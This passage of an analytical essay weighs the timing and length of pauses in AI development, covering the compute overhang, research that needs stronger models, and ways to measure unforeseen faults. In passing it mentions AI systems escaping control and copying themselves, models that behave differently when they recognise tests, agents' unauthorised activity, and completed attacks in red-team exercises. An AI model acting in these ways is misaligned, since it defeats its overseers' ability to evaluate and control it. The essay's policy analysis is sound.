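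If he is right, a delay now may be worth more than the same delay later, because researchers can still learn something from what models write. But the most dangerous faults may not exist yet.

### Research that has to wait for stronger systems

Amodei thought time had become more valuable since 2023 because models were now capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways. The same reasoning suggests that some problems will become visible only in models stronger than today's. This is partly why Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a superintelligence exists, though people would have to study it without letting it escape.

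Experiments on stronger systems may also take longer. The automated researchers' method worked because each trial needed only half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only after a model has worked on something for days, and they worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where it is easier to tell whether a change has worked. In 90 days, one researcher could run 4,320 half-hour experiments in sequence, but only 30 three-day ones. Running more in parallel would help, but it would use more computing power, and experiments running at the same time could not build on each other's results.

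This weakens the case for an early pause more than the case for a late one. It also makes security during a late pause extremely important, because the system researchers most need to study would also do the most damage if it got out.

### The overhang argument

Opponents of pauses also argue that stopping AI development makes it more dangerous when it resumes. During a pause, chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods. When the pause ends, a company can use all these improvements at once, so its next model may be far more capable than the last. This unused capacity is called an overhang, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire.

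Suppose, for illustration, that better chips and methods together triple each year what a company can get from the same money. Without a pause, the company would use these gains to build larger models gradually. After two years without training a larger model, it could jump straight to one nine times the size of its last. If each doubling is again worth 3.25 months, that jump would equal about ten months of ordinary progress. Developers would lose the chance to find and correct faults in the models in between, and society would have no time to adapt to those models.

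In this example, a two-year pause is followed by a sudden jump equal to ten months of progress, so dangerous capabilities still arrive about 14 months later than they otherwise would. Whether this is safer depends on whether researchers learn more in those 14 months than they would have learned from the skipped models. They might not if alignment work requires studying stronger systems.

Developers can also resume in small steps. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it did smaller training runs before its largest one. But after a long pause, every company would know that its rivals could suddenly leap ahead, and would feel pressure to take the largest step available. A rule limiting how much each new model could improve would help only if it bound every company.

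If countries could enforce it, an agreement could instead limit the overhang by restricting chips and research, as the MIRI treaty would. A pause might also reduce investment in new chips, since companies would expect to train fewer models, though they would still want chips to run existing ones.

The strength of the overhang argument also depends on the length of the delay. At the assumed rate, a six-week delay would add only about 14 per cent to what a company could do with the same money. The argument is therefore a serious objection to pausing development for years, but a weak one to delays as short as Anthropic's.

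It also applies differently to a company that has finished its system and is holding it back. The system doesn't become more capable during the delay, so people don't face a sudden jump in what they have to align. But by launch there may be more and better chips for it to run on. If it then escaped control, it could make more copies of itself, and people might have less time to respond.

### Months or years

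People who expect a delay to improve safety a lot within months can point to the automated researchers and the many known safeguards that companies have yet to apply everywhere. Amodei hopes for large gains from an extra year or two, whereas the AI Futures Project expects to need many years. Both sides may be right about different parts of the problem, since known faults may be quick to fix while unknown ones could take much longer.

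The useful measurement would be how often a new model has a serious fault that its developer had not predicted or found before release. It could help to train an AI on the faults of earlier models and see whether it can predict those of the next generation, as Chen and colleagues propose. Researchers could make such predictions now and check them against each new model.

If a given amount of safety work reliably halved the risk from these surprises, a developer could estimate how long to wait. Cutting the risk to a tenth takes a little over three halvings. That would require a delay of about seven months if each halving took two months, or more than three years if each took a year. Three years is longer than any current estimate of the American lead over China.

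A rise in the count of reported faults can mean only that people are searching harder. OpenAI, for example, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July, when it began looking back through their records. To make the count comparable, outside evaluators would have to put a similar effort into each model. They would also have to examine real work, because a model that recognises tests might show some faults only outside them.

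The most important question is whether the surprises would become rarer as models became more capable. Early evidence from AISI's exercise suggests that one kind of fault has become more common. Across three successive OpenAI models, the share of runs with a completed attack rose each time.
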